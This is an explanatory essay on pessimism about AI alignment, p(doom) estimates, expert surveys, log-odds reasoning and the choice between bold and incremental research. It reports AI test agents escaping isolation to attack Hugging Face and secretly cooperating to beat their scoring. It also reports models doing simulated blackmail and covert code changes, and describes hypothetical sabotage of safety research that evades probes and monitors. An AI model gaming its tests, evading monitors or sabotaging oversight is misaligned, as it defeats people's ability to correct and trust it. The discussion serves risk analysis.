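# Pessimism about AI alignment and the choice of what to work on

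## What pessimism about alignment is, and what it might decide

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. Current systems already fail at this in small ways. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* (2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have run controlled experiments in which leading models engaged in simulated blackmail and covertly changed code. People can check what a system did in a staged test, but the problem is harder when a system's makers can no longer check its work.

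Much of the worry therefore concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work. Writers draw that line in different places, and some instead discuss superintelligence, AI that is smarter than the smartest people. Some people who work on the risk think humanity will probably fail to align such systems. If they are right, what they spend their careers on may matter a good deal, and the best choice may differ from the one they would make if they expected alignment to succeed.

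### What a p(doom) refers to

People in the field often express their worry as p(doom), the probability they assign to AI causing human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls this number subjective and notes that there is no standard method for calculating it, since nothing like the event has ever happened. The explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* compares this degree of belief to giving a sports team a 20% chance of winning and being willing to bet against it at 4 to 1, even if the two teams have never met. Well-known researchers' guesses range from 0% to almost 100%, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). Much of that spread is real disagreement, but some of it may come from people answering different questions.

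People who estimate the probability of AI doom may have different events in mind. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates three outcomes. Extinction means that no living human remains. After an irreversible collapse, people may still be alive, but they have permanently lost the capacity to keep or rebuild a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, humanity loses its influence over the long-term course of civilisation and any realistic way of regaining it, though people could still live in material comfort. Nathan Barnard's *Taboo P(doom)* points out that two people can quote the same figure when one is thinking of everyone dying and the other of a slow loss of control in which nobody dies, and that the two dangers plausibly call for different remedies. People also disagree about whether extinction counts as doom. *Quick polls on AGI doom*, which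 was meant to find out how people define the word, included extinction as an option because some people argue that it isn't doom.

In 2023, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who once ran the language-model alignment team at OpenAI, estimated a 22% chance of an AI takeover, a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of building powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity will have irreversibly messed up its future within the same ten years. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reproduces these estimates. Any of the three could be called his p(doom). They also show why a p(doom) is not the probability that alignment fails. Christiano assigned 9 of the 20 percentage points for most humans dying to causes other than takeover, such as more destructive war or terrorism. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that human misuse may begin with a system that works exactly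 as intended.

Estimates also cover different periods. Christiano's covers the ten years after someone builds powerful AI, whenever that is. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. A footnote in Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) mentions a podcaster who apparently uses "p(doom)" to mean the chance of death by AI at any point in the indefinite future.

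A person's p(doom) can vary greatly with the period it covers, even if their beliefs stay the same. Suppose a woman doubts that present methods will lead to AGI, but thinks that AGI would have a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe soon after it is built. She gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. Her p(doom) is then about 6% for 2030 and 54% for 2100. A commenter under King's essay suspects that quite a few people hold roughly this view. Another suggests splitting the number into the chance that AGI arrives and the chance of doom if it does, which would at least show where two people disagree.

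Two more ambiguities affect the choice of work. Many people who give estimates don't say what response to the risk they assume. Another commenter on King's essay argues that p(doom) might be much lower under effective global regulation than if people do nothing, and that a single figure makes the risk look fixed. A reader of *Taboo P(doom)* noticed that the phrase can mean either the chance that a catastrophe will happen or the chance that it is already inevitable. Someone who puts 80% on a catastrophe happening may think nearly all of that 80% is avoidable, while someone who puts 80% on its being inevitable can hope to affect only the other 20% of cases.

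### Four things that "pessimism" can mean

The word "pessimism" is even looser. A pessimist about alignment may think that humanity has a low chance of survival, that present research has a low chance of working, or that her own work has a low chance of mattering, or she may just feel gloomy. "Survival" here means avoiding whichever catastrophe the speaker has in mind.

Four hypothetical people work at a research institute. Ana puts the chance of survival at 15%. She thinks the known methods would work but that companies in a race will skip them. Her project makes those methods cheaper to use, she has good reason to think it could improve the odds, and she is in excellent spirits. Ben thinks the known methods are hopeless, but he puts the chance of survival at 90% because he expects governments to halt AI development until someone finds better ones. He is happily helping to draft a treaty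 to do this. Chitra expects survival, trusts the research and sleeps well, but she knows that many others could do her job and doubts that anything would change if she left. Dan also expects survival and trusts the research, and he is confident that his own work is useful, but he is miserable.

Real statements often combine several of these. Hubinger's estimate that the chance of everyone's death is above 10% is about survival, and he could hold it while thinking survival likely. He also made a judgment about research, saying that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and is "not clearly on track to", as CBS News reported. A listener who hears only "pessimist" can easily confuse the two, and may conclude that there is no point in joining the field, though neither claim implies that.

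Each belief affects a different part of the decision. A low chance of survival affects how much a given improvement is worth, which is the starting point of the argument for bold attempts. Doubt about present research is a reason to look for other research or to work on gaining time, even for Ben, who expects humanity to survive. Whatever the odds of survival, almost anyone in a large field has only a tiny chance of doing work that decides the outcome. A tiny chance can still be worth a career, because a person who lowered the risk of everyone's death by one in 100,000 would save, on average, some 80,000 of the roughly 8 billion people alive. Mood is poor evidence about AI, though it may determine how long someone can keep going.

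### Incremental work, bold attempts and neglect

Incremental work is likely to improve the situation a little, while a bold attempt will probably achieve nothing but would change the odds greatly if it succeeded. These labels describe how likely different results are. They have little to do with how daring the people are or how large their budget is, and neither is meant as praise.

Suppose the chance of survival is 10%. One project will almost certainly raise it to 10.1%. Another has a one in a hundred chance of raising it to 20%, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. On average, each adds about a tenth of a percentage point, so the definitions alone give no reason to prefer bold or incremental work. Someone who argues for bold work has to show either that actual bold projects do better on average than actual incremental ones, or that the average is the wrong thing to compare.

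An approach is neglected when it has few people or little money relative to what it could usefully absorb. By this definition, an idea that nobody pursues because it cannot work is unpopular but not neglected. A field with a thousand researchers may still be neglected if it has good uses for ten thousand.

Whether a project is bold is a separate question from whether it is neglected, though discussions of pessimism often treat the two as a pair. Trying to prove mathematically that a superintelligent system will stay safe would be bold even if hundreds of teams were already working on it. Correcting scoring errors in published safety tests is modest work with a small and fairly sure benefit, but it may well be neglected because it brings little credit. A person who wants to do what others are leaving undone will therefore not always end up with a long shot.

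### Odds, log odds and bits

Probabilities are awkward for comparing efforts when the chance of success is very small, and people in this debate often use odds instead. The odds of survival are the chance of survival divided by the chance of failure. A 10% chance of survival gives odds of 10 to 90, or 1 to 9, and an even chance gives odds of 1 to 1.

Doubling the odds of survival is different from doubling its probability. If the odds are 1 to 9, the probability is 10%. Doubling the odds gives 2 to 9, which is two chances in eleven, or 18.2%, somewhat less than 20%. The gap is much wider at even odds, where doubling the odds raises the probability from 50% to 66.7%, while doubling the probability would make survival certain.

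Log odds, the logarithm of the odds, are useful because they turn multiplication into addition. In base 2, each doubling of the odds adds exactly 1, a unit called a bit. The table shows the effect of one bit at three starting points.

| Chance of survival before | Odds before | Odds after one bit | Log odds, before and after | Chance of survival after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
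| 1% | 1 to 99 | 2 to 99 | −6.6, −5.6 | 1.98% | 0.98 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 2 to 9 | −3.2, −2.2 | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 0, 1 | 66.7% | 16.7 |

The same bit adds about 17 times as much probability at 50% as it does at 1%. Above 50% the gain shrinks again, and at 90% one bit raises the probability only to 94.7%. Someone who counts in percentage points will therefore think an effort at 1% is almost worthless, while someone who counts in bits will value it as much as the same effort at 50%.

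The case for counting in bits is that they add up. If two efforts each double the odds of survival and don't interfere with each other, together they contribute two bits and multiply the odds by four. Reaching an even chance takes about 6.6 bits from a 1% chance of survival and about 3.2 from 10%. The early bits barely raise the percentage, but without them the later ones could not make survival a realistic prospect. This arithmetic doesn't show whether anyone can expect that many bits to arrive.

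A figure in bits is also as vague as the p(doom) it comes from. Christiano's 20% for the death of most humans gives odds of 4 to 1 that most people live through those ten years. His 46% for an irreversibly spoiled future gives odds of about 1.2 to 1 of avoiding that. Although both estimates are his, the odds differ by nearly 1.8 bits.

### The question

The debate about what a pessimist should do took off in April 2022, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment non-profit, published an essay calling humanity's prospects all but hopeless. He urged people to work at raising the log odds of survival anyway. Jeffrey Ladish replied the same month with *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. He accepted the grim odds and the goal but objected to the frame of mind, writing that he had "detached my grimometer" because it was not helping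 him. Neither essay settles whether someone who thinks humanity will probably fail should spend their career on a bold attempt, perhaps one that hardly anyone else is making, or on incremental work that will probably help a little. The answer depends in part on how poor the odds are.

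## Whether the odds look grim

Most AI researchers who answer surveys think a permanent catastrophe is unlikely, but they don't treat the chance as negligible. AI Impacts, a research group that has run four large surveys since 2016, published its latest results in September 2026 from answers collected in December 2024. It asked how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the survey. Across three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

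The median had doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10%, but opinion changed less than that suggests. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the mean in 2023 was already 16.2%. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Christiano put the share of respondents who gave at least 10% that year at 40%. Because many respondents choose round numbers, a rise in that share from 40% to 51% is enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

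The answers from December 2024 predate the incidents of summer 2026, which might have changed people's minds. Cybernews, a technology publication, polled 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. More than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. That share is no higher than the one AI Impacts found, but the sample is small and the question was different, so the comparison could miss a real shift. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, while 9.7% expected an extremely bad effect.

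Many of these researchers worry more about other dangers than about misalignment. When Cybernews asked about the chief danger of the next ten years, 37.9% chose malicious use and 28.2% chose economic and political effects, such as a few companies gaining too much power. Both ranked above systems that pursue aims their makers didn't intend. Similarly, 83% of the AI Impacts respondents had substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. Some of the 10% in the main survey therefore covers catastrophes that a complete solution to alignment would not prevent.

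Forecasting panels often consider disasters much smaller than human extinction. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of accurate prediction, how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. In that survey, conducted in May and June 2026, the median expert answered 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. A single bad accident could meet that threshold, so these forecasts are little evidence of whether humanity will survive.

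Another panel's results are more useful to someone choosing what to work on, because its members considered what precautions could achieve. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI over three rounds of questions. They judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if people carry on as usual. When they assumed practical safeguards, the number fell to five, according to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The experts evidently think ordinary precautions could considerably reduce the risk of disasters of that size, if people adopt them.

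People who work on AI risk tend to give higher figures. In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields answered a survey before a summit. Their median estimate for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their mean was 34%. So even in this group, the typical respondent thinks humanity will probably avoid both outcomes, though the minority view that it probably won't is not rare among the best-known people in the field.

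Some of those people work, or used to work, at the companies building the systems. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, collects three estimates of the risk of extinction from September 2026. Hubinger of Anthropic gave the figure of more than 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave about 50% without stating a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. At a constant annual risk, Hubinger's minimum is about 1% a year and Williams's figure is about 33% a year. These annual figures are proportionally much further apart than 10% and 70%, though Williams's assumes that nobody intervenes.

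None of these figures is an estimate of whether alignment research will be finished in time, which matters more for choosing what to work on. Pessimists' reasons for expecting failure can help in judging whether it will be.

### The pessimists' case and the replies to it

The case for poor odds rests largely on three premises: that developers will have few chances to correct a serious failure, that their training methods reward systems for looking aligned whether or not they are, and that competition pushes companies to go ahead before they know whether their systems are aligned.

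In the older form of the argument that we have few chances to get alignment right, one new system becomes so capable so quickly that it can seize control before anyone reacts. The best reply is that engineers usually learn from failures. When a bridge falls, they build the next one differently, and they can respond to a misbehaving chatbot the same way. New models are also expensive and improve fairly gradually, so no single one is likely to get far ahead of the others.

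Hubinger accepts much of this reply. In an exchange with readers of his 2025 essay, he agreed that one new model was unlikely to be able to take over the world directly. He worries instead that a misaligned model helping to design its successor could secretly sabotage the safety research and train the successor to share its aims, leaving any takeover to a more capable later model. By then, people might also have voluntarily given these systems a lot of power. David Krueger, who runs a non-profit working on large-scale risks from AI, points out in the Los Angeles Times piece *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that people are already delegating more and more decisions to AI, including life-or-death ones in war.

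One of Hubinger's critics thinks the same chain of models could work in humanity's favour. If today's model is aligned, it can help people align the next one. The next model is less capable than today's for most of its training, so developers can give it good values early and then maintain them. Repeating this enough times could lead to an aligned superintelligence. Hubinger called this the main hope and thought it had a reasonable chance of working, but he said developers still relied heavily on direct human review to catch problems.

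They also disagreed about whether each step gets harder. Hubinger argued that capabilities grow exponentially, so the gap between one model and the next keeps widening. Another reader answered that this depends on how capability is measured. The length of task that models can complete has grown exponentially, but an index built from their benchmark scores has risen roughly linearly. Neither measure shows how reliably an older model, with human help, can catch a newer one misbehaving, which is what matters. Researchers can test this, at least while people can still check the answers themselves.

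Fast progress could weaken the optimists' reply even if every step is manageable, because learning from small failures takes time. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites preliminary evidence that automating AI research could compress years of advances into months or less. Suppose a developer needs four months to understand and correct a failure. If a new generation of models arrives every year, the developer can do this three times per generation, but if one arrives every month, it will have replaced the faulty model several times before it finishes the correction.

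Developers mostly shape a model by rewarding behaviour that a person or another model judges to be good. A model whose goal is honesty can receive the same reward as one that has learned what the judges look for. Hubinger adds that future training may put heavy pressure on models to pursue goals for which gaining resources and avoiding shutdown are directly useful. A model that scores well would then have learned to do both.

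The best reply is that developers can examine more than a model's behaviour. They can have other models read the reasoning a system writes down before it answers, and they can use probes, small programs trained to detect particular information in a model's internal activity. Models also learn mostly from human writing, so they may end up thinking more like people than like single-minded optimisers. The critic expects that a model trained to accept correction will generally do so.

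These tools help most against elaborate deception. A model planning a long fraud will probably need to write some of it down, but Hubinger notes that a model could ruin an experiment by reversing a single sign, which takes hardly any reasoning. Cross-checking the research and planting fake opportunities for sabotage would make this harder to hide. These methods make undetected failure less likely, but they don't yet give developers a dependable way to fix the problems they find. If developers train a model until the probe stops detecting dishonesty, the model may have become honest, or it may be dishonest in a way the probe can no longer detect.

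Competition can push developers to skip safety methods, which are useless if nobody applies them. A company that stops for six months to investigate a worrying result may lose customers and staff to one that doesn't, and governments similarly fear falling behind each other. One expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing the race could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War.

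But the developers also share an interest in not losing control, and in 2026 they began to say so. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, called for a slower pace on 12 September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him. Irving thought this was too little. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, he said that the companies exaggerate how far this is a pure coordination problem, since any of them could stop on its own. There is also public support for compulsion. In a poll of more than 1,300 likely US voters, 68% backed a proposed law that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, as Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports. That is still far from an enforced law, and further from a treaty, but it does show that the race is not fixed and that people who assume it is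 may be too pessimistic.

Someone who finds all three premises plausible still has to decide how they combine. Suppose she gives each a 70% chance of being true and treats them as independent. If a catastrophe requires all three, its chance is 34%. If any one is enough, its chance is 97%. Much of the disagreement about p(doom) comes from this choice, with pessimists thinking that any of many problems could cause a disaster and sceptics thinking that a disaster requires several things to go wrong together.

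These particular premises look more like a chain. Competition does less harm if the systems turn out aligned anyway, and a deceptive system is less dangerous if people can catch it and try again. But there may be several such chains. Hubinger described more than one scenario and gave each less than a 50% chance of leading to catastrophe. Three independent scenarios with a 20% chance each would give a combined chance of 49%, while three that nearly always happen together would give little more than 20%. A person can therefore doubt every specific story about how AI goes wrong and still consistently think the overall chance is about even.

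### How much work is left

Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, has a well-known diagram that ranks possible difficulty levels for alignment, from "trivial" through "steam engine", "Apollo" and "P vs. NP" to "impossible". Apollo stands for an enormous engineering project that can be solved with money and people. P vs. NP stands for a problem that needs a new idea. It is a famous open problem in mathematics about whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check.

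The 2026 essay *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* tries to put numbers on this scale by counting the years of full-time work each problem took.

| Problem | Person-years of work | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Making steam engines safe | 15,000 to 30,000 | about 200 years |
| The Apollo programme and the rocketry that led to it | 3.3 to 3.7 million | 69 years |
| P versus NP, so far | 3,000 to 6,000 | 55 years |
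| AI safety and alignment, so far | 3,600 to 27,000 | 25 years |

The figures are very rough. The essay's author got them largely by asking AI models for estimates, and one of ChatGPT's ranges for alignment did not overlap with Claude's. But errors of that size need not change the comparison, because the figures for steam engines and Apollo differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

The essay then compares alignment with the other fields after the same amount of work. After about 10,000 person-years, engineers had nearly finished making steam engines safe. Rocket engineers reached that total in about 1950, when they were starting to improve on captured German missiles and were two decades from landing people on the Moon. Alignment seems to the author less advanced than steam engine safety was at that point and somewhat more advanced than rocketry, perhaps 10% to 20% done. If progress is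 proportional to effort, alignment will take 50,000 to 100,000 person-years in total, which is several times what steam engine safety took and a small fraction of what Apollo took.

That total allows a crude check on whether the work will finish in time. If the field has long doubled in size every three years and continues to, the total amount of work ever done also doubles every three years. Growing that total by the required factor of five to ten takes 2.3 to 3.3 doublings, or about seven to ten years. With a doubling every 18 months, it would take half as long.

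Whether seven to ten years is soon enough depends on a person's timelines. The AI Impacts respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, which would leave the field several years to spare. Someone who expects such machines by 2030 would conclude that the field will be late, and the essay reaches the same conclusion based on its author's timelines. It recommends more than doubling the field's growth rate and, if possible, gaining extra time. AI systems that do alignment research themselves could shorten the seven to ten years, if people can trust the results.

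The calculation assumes that present work adds up to a solution, which the most pessimistic researchers deny. The essay suggests that to see alignment as comparable in difficulty to P versus NP, a person must believe that most current work won't carry over to superintelligence and that success requires some abstract advance that almost nobody is working on or able to work on. If so, hiring ten times as many people to do the current work would achieve little.

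The essay doubts that the odds are grim, because safety in most fields comes from adding one precaution after another. Aviation became safe as people removed many separate causes of accidents, rather than through a single discovery. The comparison is reasonable but not decisive. Aircraft designers also needed a theory of how air flows, and they learned from repeated crashes what they had missed. If superintelligent systems fail in ways that weaker ones never do, researchers may not have a comparable theory or comparable failures to learn from until it is too late.

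Two people with the same p(doom) may need to do different work, depending on why they expect failure. Someone who thinks a tractable project will fail only because it lacks time and staff has good reason to join it, but someone who thinks the project is aimed at the wrong thing does not.

### The evidence of 2026

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack, the agents got out of an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study dangerous behaviour in AI systems, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, SMARTmania reports. About 700 of them took part in the attack, mainly to learn how the test scored them and to beat it. The researchers running the test had not known what was happening, and other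 developers soon disclosed similar incidents, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article.

The attack directly supports the pessimists' premise about training. The agents had a score to maximise, and they pursued it in a way their makers would never have approved. Worryingly, hundreds of them also cooperated without the testers noticing. A safety plan that relies on one model to report another looks weaker if models can cooperate so easily.

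On the other side, this is the sort of limited failure that optimists expect people to learn from. People discovered it, outside investigators examined it and the public found out. The agents were trying to get a better result on a test, which is far from seeking power over anyone. If the optimists are right, such failures should become rarer as developers respond, even as models grow more capable. Similar attacks that keep happening on a larger scale, despite serious attempts to prevent them, would be much stronger evidence for the pessimists than the first attack was.

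It would be a mistake to change one's estimate too much in either direction after one incident. Suppose an incident like this was twice as likely if the pessimists are right as it was if they are wrong. Someone who began with a 10% chance of catastrophe should then move to about 18%. To reach 90%, they would have to think the incident was 81 times as likely if the pessimists are right.

The good behaviour of present models is weak evidence too. Common Dreams reports that Hubinger said in September that "the risk from present models is low", in the same statement as his estimate for the next decade. These judgments are consistent, because he expects the problem to get harder as models improve. Most pessimists never expected the systems of 2026 to be capable of killing everyone. If an optimist was 99% sure that humanity would survive this long and a pessimist was 95% sure, its survival hardly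 favours either of them.

Informed people have drawn different conclusions from the last few years. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* reports that its author has become more hopeful over the last half-decade, mainly because of how language models turned out and the progress researchers have made in aligning them. Christiano said in September that he now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). They may both be right, if alignment has gone better than people feared but capabilities have arrived sooner.

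### How far to trust the estimates

People who give estimates of doom are not a random sample. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey, roughly three times the mean among researchers surveyed in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference partly to who chose to attend, though the wording also differed slightly and AI had advanced in the meantime. Surveys of people who work on AI risk have the same problem. Many of them took their jobs because they already thought the risk was high, and anyone who looked into it and found the arguments weak probably works on something else.

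Selection could affect the AI Impacts results as well, since only about a tenth of the 19,874 researchers it invited replied. In his comment on the 2023 survey, Christiano considered what would happen if worried researchers were three times as likely to answer as the rest. The 40% of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe would then represent only about 20% of researchers. With the same severe correction, the 51% in the latest survey would represent about 26%. In 2023, AI Impacts found that most of the groups it could compare had responded at similar rates, but it could not tell how worried non-respondents were.

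The bias may also run in the opposite direction. AI Impacts invited people who had published at six leading academic venues. The companies building the most capable models now publish less there, so their staff are probably underrepresented. Nobody knows whether adding them would raise the average. They have seen the newest systems, but their jobs and shares may influence their answers. SMARTmania reports that Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, one of twelve current and former AI company employees whom the non-profit Palisade Research interviewed, told viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her. Palisade found its interviewees through its contacts, and admits that they are unrepresentative and that safety staff are overrepresented.

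Small changes in wording can also produce contradictory answers. In the 2022 survey, the median chance of a catastrophe from humans failing to control AI was 10%, while the median chance of one from AI for any reason was 5% (Grace, 2022). The first event is part of the second, so it can't be more likely. In the latest survey, respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but gave even odds that every occupation would be automated only by 2098. The definitions differ a little, but surely not enough to explain a 56-year gap. Many respondents probably have no settled probability in mind and produce one when asked.

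Lists of famous people's estimates are worse, because they often mix different questions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists estimates from under 0.01% for AI scientist Yann LeCun to 99.9% for AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. It lists Christiano at 46%, which is the highest of his three estimates and covers the broadest outcome.

The estimates are also not independent. Someone who is not a specialist may find the arguments fairly persuasive, notice that specialists are more worried than he is, and settle on 5% as a compromise. If a hundred people do this, the average of their answers is mostly the specialists' view with a lower number. The specialists in turn read the same essays and often work in the same few offices, so surveying more of them won't cancel out a mistake they share. Those who study the risk full time have also put more effort into developing the case for high risk than into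 looking carefully for its flaws. Defenders of the high estimates reply that the arguments are now decades old and that critics have had plenty of opportunity to find flaws in them.

The deepest problem with forecasts of human extinction is that they have no track record, and nobody will ever be able to score one that comes true. The Forecasting Research Institute can check over time whether its panel is right about how fast AI improves, but even forecasts of AI progress have been unstable. Between the surveys of 2022 and 2024, the AI Impacts respondents' date for machines outdoing people at every task moved from 2059 to 2042. According to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade didn't seem unreasonable,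 but also that "Nobody knows how to estimate it".

If nobody knows how to estimate the chance of a catastrophe from AI, nobody can justifiably be sure that it is only 0.1%, and even 5% would be an extraordinary risk to everyone's life. But a person who is certain that humanity will fail can't base that certainty on surveys or on the opinions of people in the field, most of whom don't share it. She needs specific reasons to think that learning from failures won't work and that present research is aimed at the wrong target. A person who is less sure might ask whether she would choose different work at a 10% chance of failure than at a 60% chance. If she wouldn't, she has little reason to keep refining the number.

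## Why poor odds may favour bold attempts

The basic case for bold attempts is that if humanity will probably fail to align AI, a modest improvement may hardly change its chances, and a long shot that fails can't make them much worse. Whether this holds depends on how research affects the chance of survival. Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, suggested a simple model of this in a comment under Yudkowsky's essay.

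Kwa supposed that humanity solves alignment if the quality of its research passes some threshold. Nobody knows how good the research will be, but additional work shifts the whole range of possible results upwards. If the probabilities across that range follow a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped, each unit of quality gained adds the same amount to the log odds of survival, however high the threshold is.

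### Why equal work buys less at the bottom

Let m be the expected quality of the research, t the threshold, and s a number that measures how widely the possible results spread. The distance from the threshold, in units of that spread, is x = (m − t)/s. With a logistic distribution, the chance p that the research passes the threshold is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

where e is about 2.718. Plotting p against x gives the S-shaped logistic success curve. Dividing p by the chance of failure, 1 − p, gives odds of e^x, so the log odds are simply x. (These are natural logarithms, in which one bit is about 0.69.) Raising m by one unit always raises x by 1/s, and t makes no difference to that.

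The survival this buys depends on the slope of the curve:

dp/dx = e^−x / (1 + e^−x)² = p(1 − p)

The slope is 0.25 at a 50% chance of survival, 0.09 at 10% and about 0.01 at 1%. A small project that raises x by 0.1 therefore adds about 2.5 percentage points at 50%, 0.9 at 10% and 0.1 at 1%. Extra work changes the outcome only when the research would otherwise have fallen just short. This is much more likely at even odds than at the bottom of the curve, where nearly all the possible results are too far below the threshold for a small project to make up the difference.

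People who disagree about the risk can still agree about the value of a piece of research if they measure it in log odds. In the same discussion, Christiano gave a hypothetical example in which a spectacular advance might lower his probability of doom from 20% to 10% and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. Although Christiano's estimate halves while Yudkowsky's barely changes, the advance is worth 1.2 bits to Christiano and 1.0 to Yudkowsky, and they mostly disagree about how much else is still needed.

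The claim that equal work adds equal bits depends on the logistic shape, which Kwa assumed and nobody has measured. If the possible results instead follow a normal distribution, a project that raises their average by a quarter of a standard deviation adds 0.93 bits when the chance of survival was 1%, but only 0.58 bits when it was 50%. With a distribution that gives more weight to extreme results, the same project could add far fewer bits at 1% than at 50%. But even with the normal distribution, the project adds only 0.9 percentage points to a 1% chance and 9.9 to a 50% chance, so the main lesson still holds.

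Where humanity is on the curve therefore matters a great deal. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, replied to Yudkowsky in 2023 that humanity is not stuck at the bottom. He thought there was more than a 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field hardly grew and made no surprising discoveries. Systems of roughly human ability might be easy to align, because they learn human concepts from human writing and may need only a little further training to act on the right ones. Developers could also train some models to report dangers in others. Many such systems could then do safety research, convince governments of the danger or repair security holes before anyone built something harder to control.

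Karnofsky admitted that this picture was vague and might be wishful. He found the main objections to it plausible, but thought each was less than 50% likely to be right. One of his reasons for hope has since weakened. He was encouraged that models then learned mostly by imitating text, with very little training that rewarded results, though he guessed this would change for the worse. Developers now use much more training that rewards results, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 were pursuing a score.

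His conclusion can hold even when the odds are poor, though. At a 10% chance of survival, the slope is already more than a third of its maximum and about nine times what it is at 1%. Anyone whose estimate lies between 10% and 90% can reasonably think that ordinary improvements matter. Karnofsky listed security, monitoring and a good reputation with regulators among the useful things. He contrasted this with the view that only a miracle can help, which leaves little worth doing except gaining time and looking for brilliant people with unexpected ideas.

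### The argument and its premises

The argument for boldness has four premises:

1. Success is all or nothing, so research that falls just short of the threshold is worth no more than research that falls far short.
2. The present course will probably fall well short.
3. The bold attempt has a wide enough spread of possible results to give it a real chance of passing the threshold.
4. Failure costs little, because there was little chance of survival to lose.

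If all four are true, incremental work mostly turns a bad failure into a narrow one, and the bold attempt is the better choice. This holds for cautious and reckless people alike, because when there are only two outcomes, anyone who prefers survival should choose whatever makes it most likely.

But there may be more than two outcomes. Humanity could permanently lose power and still live in material comfort, which is very different from extinction, and imperfect alignment research might be enough to get that outcome instead. Some failures could also be worse than extinction, for example if an AI system kept people alive and suffering. Even someone who is sure that everyone will die in 2040 should care about the years before then, and might reject a plan that made those years miserable for a tiny chance of survival. If success is not all or nothing, incremental work has some value below the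 threshold, and people have something to lose even when their prospects of survival are poor.

Karnofsky's reply to Yudkowsky denies that the present course will fall well short. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* gives that premise more support, estimating that the field has done perhaps a tenth of the work. A reader objected that the rest should go faster because researchers now have better tools and can run cheap experiments. The author replied that the estimate rested overwhelmingly on progress from roughly the last five years, when researchers already had many of these advantages. But if the plan is sound, a field with most of its work still ahead needs more people and time more than it needs a long shot.

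Yudkowsky himself gives the best reason to doubt that bold attempts have a real chance of success. He compares alignment to building rockets, where design mistakes usually make the rocket explode and rarely make it fly better than planned. He thinks that in such a field, a scheme that seems 40% likely to work has practically no chance, and one that seems certain to work may have only a 50% chance. If he is right, people who accept his estimate of the risk have reason to expect less from their own bold ideas.

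An idea that is unlikely to work doesn't necessarily have a wide spread of possible results, since most such ideas would achieve little even if everything went well. Someone proposing a bold attempt needs a specific reason to think it would transform the situation if it succeeded, such as that its method would keep working on systems far more capable than any people can test.

If a bold attempt can do serious harm, it is wrong to assume that little is lost when it fails. The size of the loss depends on how likely survival was beforehand. A failure that halves the odds of survival lowers the chance from 1% to about 0.5%, or from 50% to about 33%. Even a harmless failure takes up time that people could have spent on other work, so the fair comparison is between the bold attempt and the best incremental project the same people could have done.

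### Two projects compared

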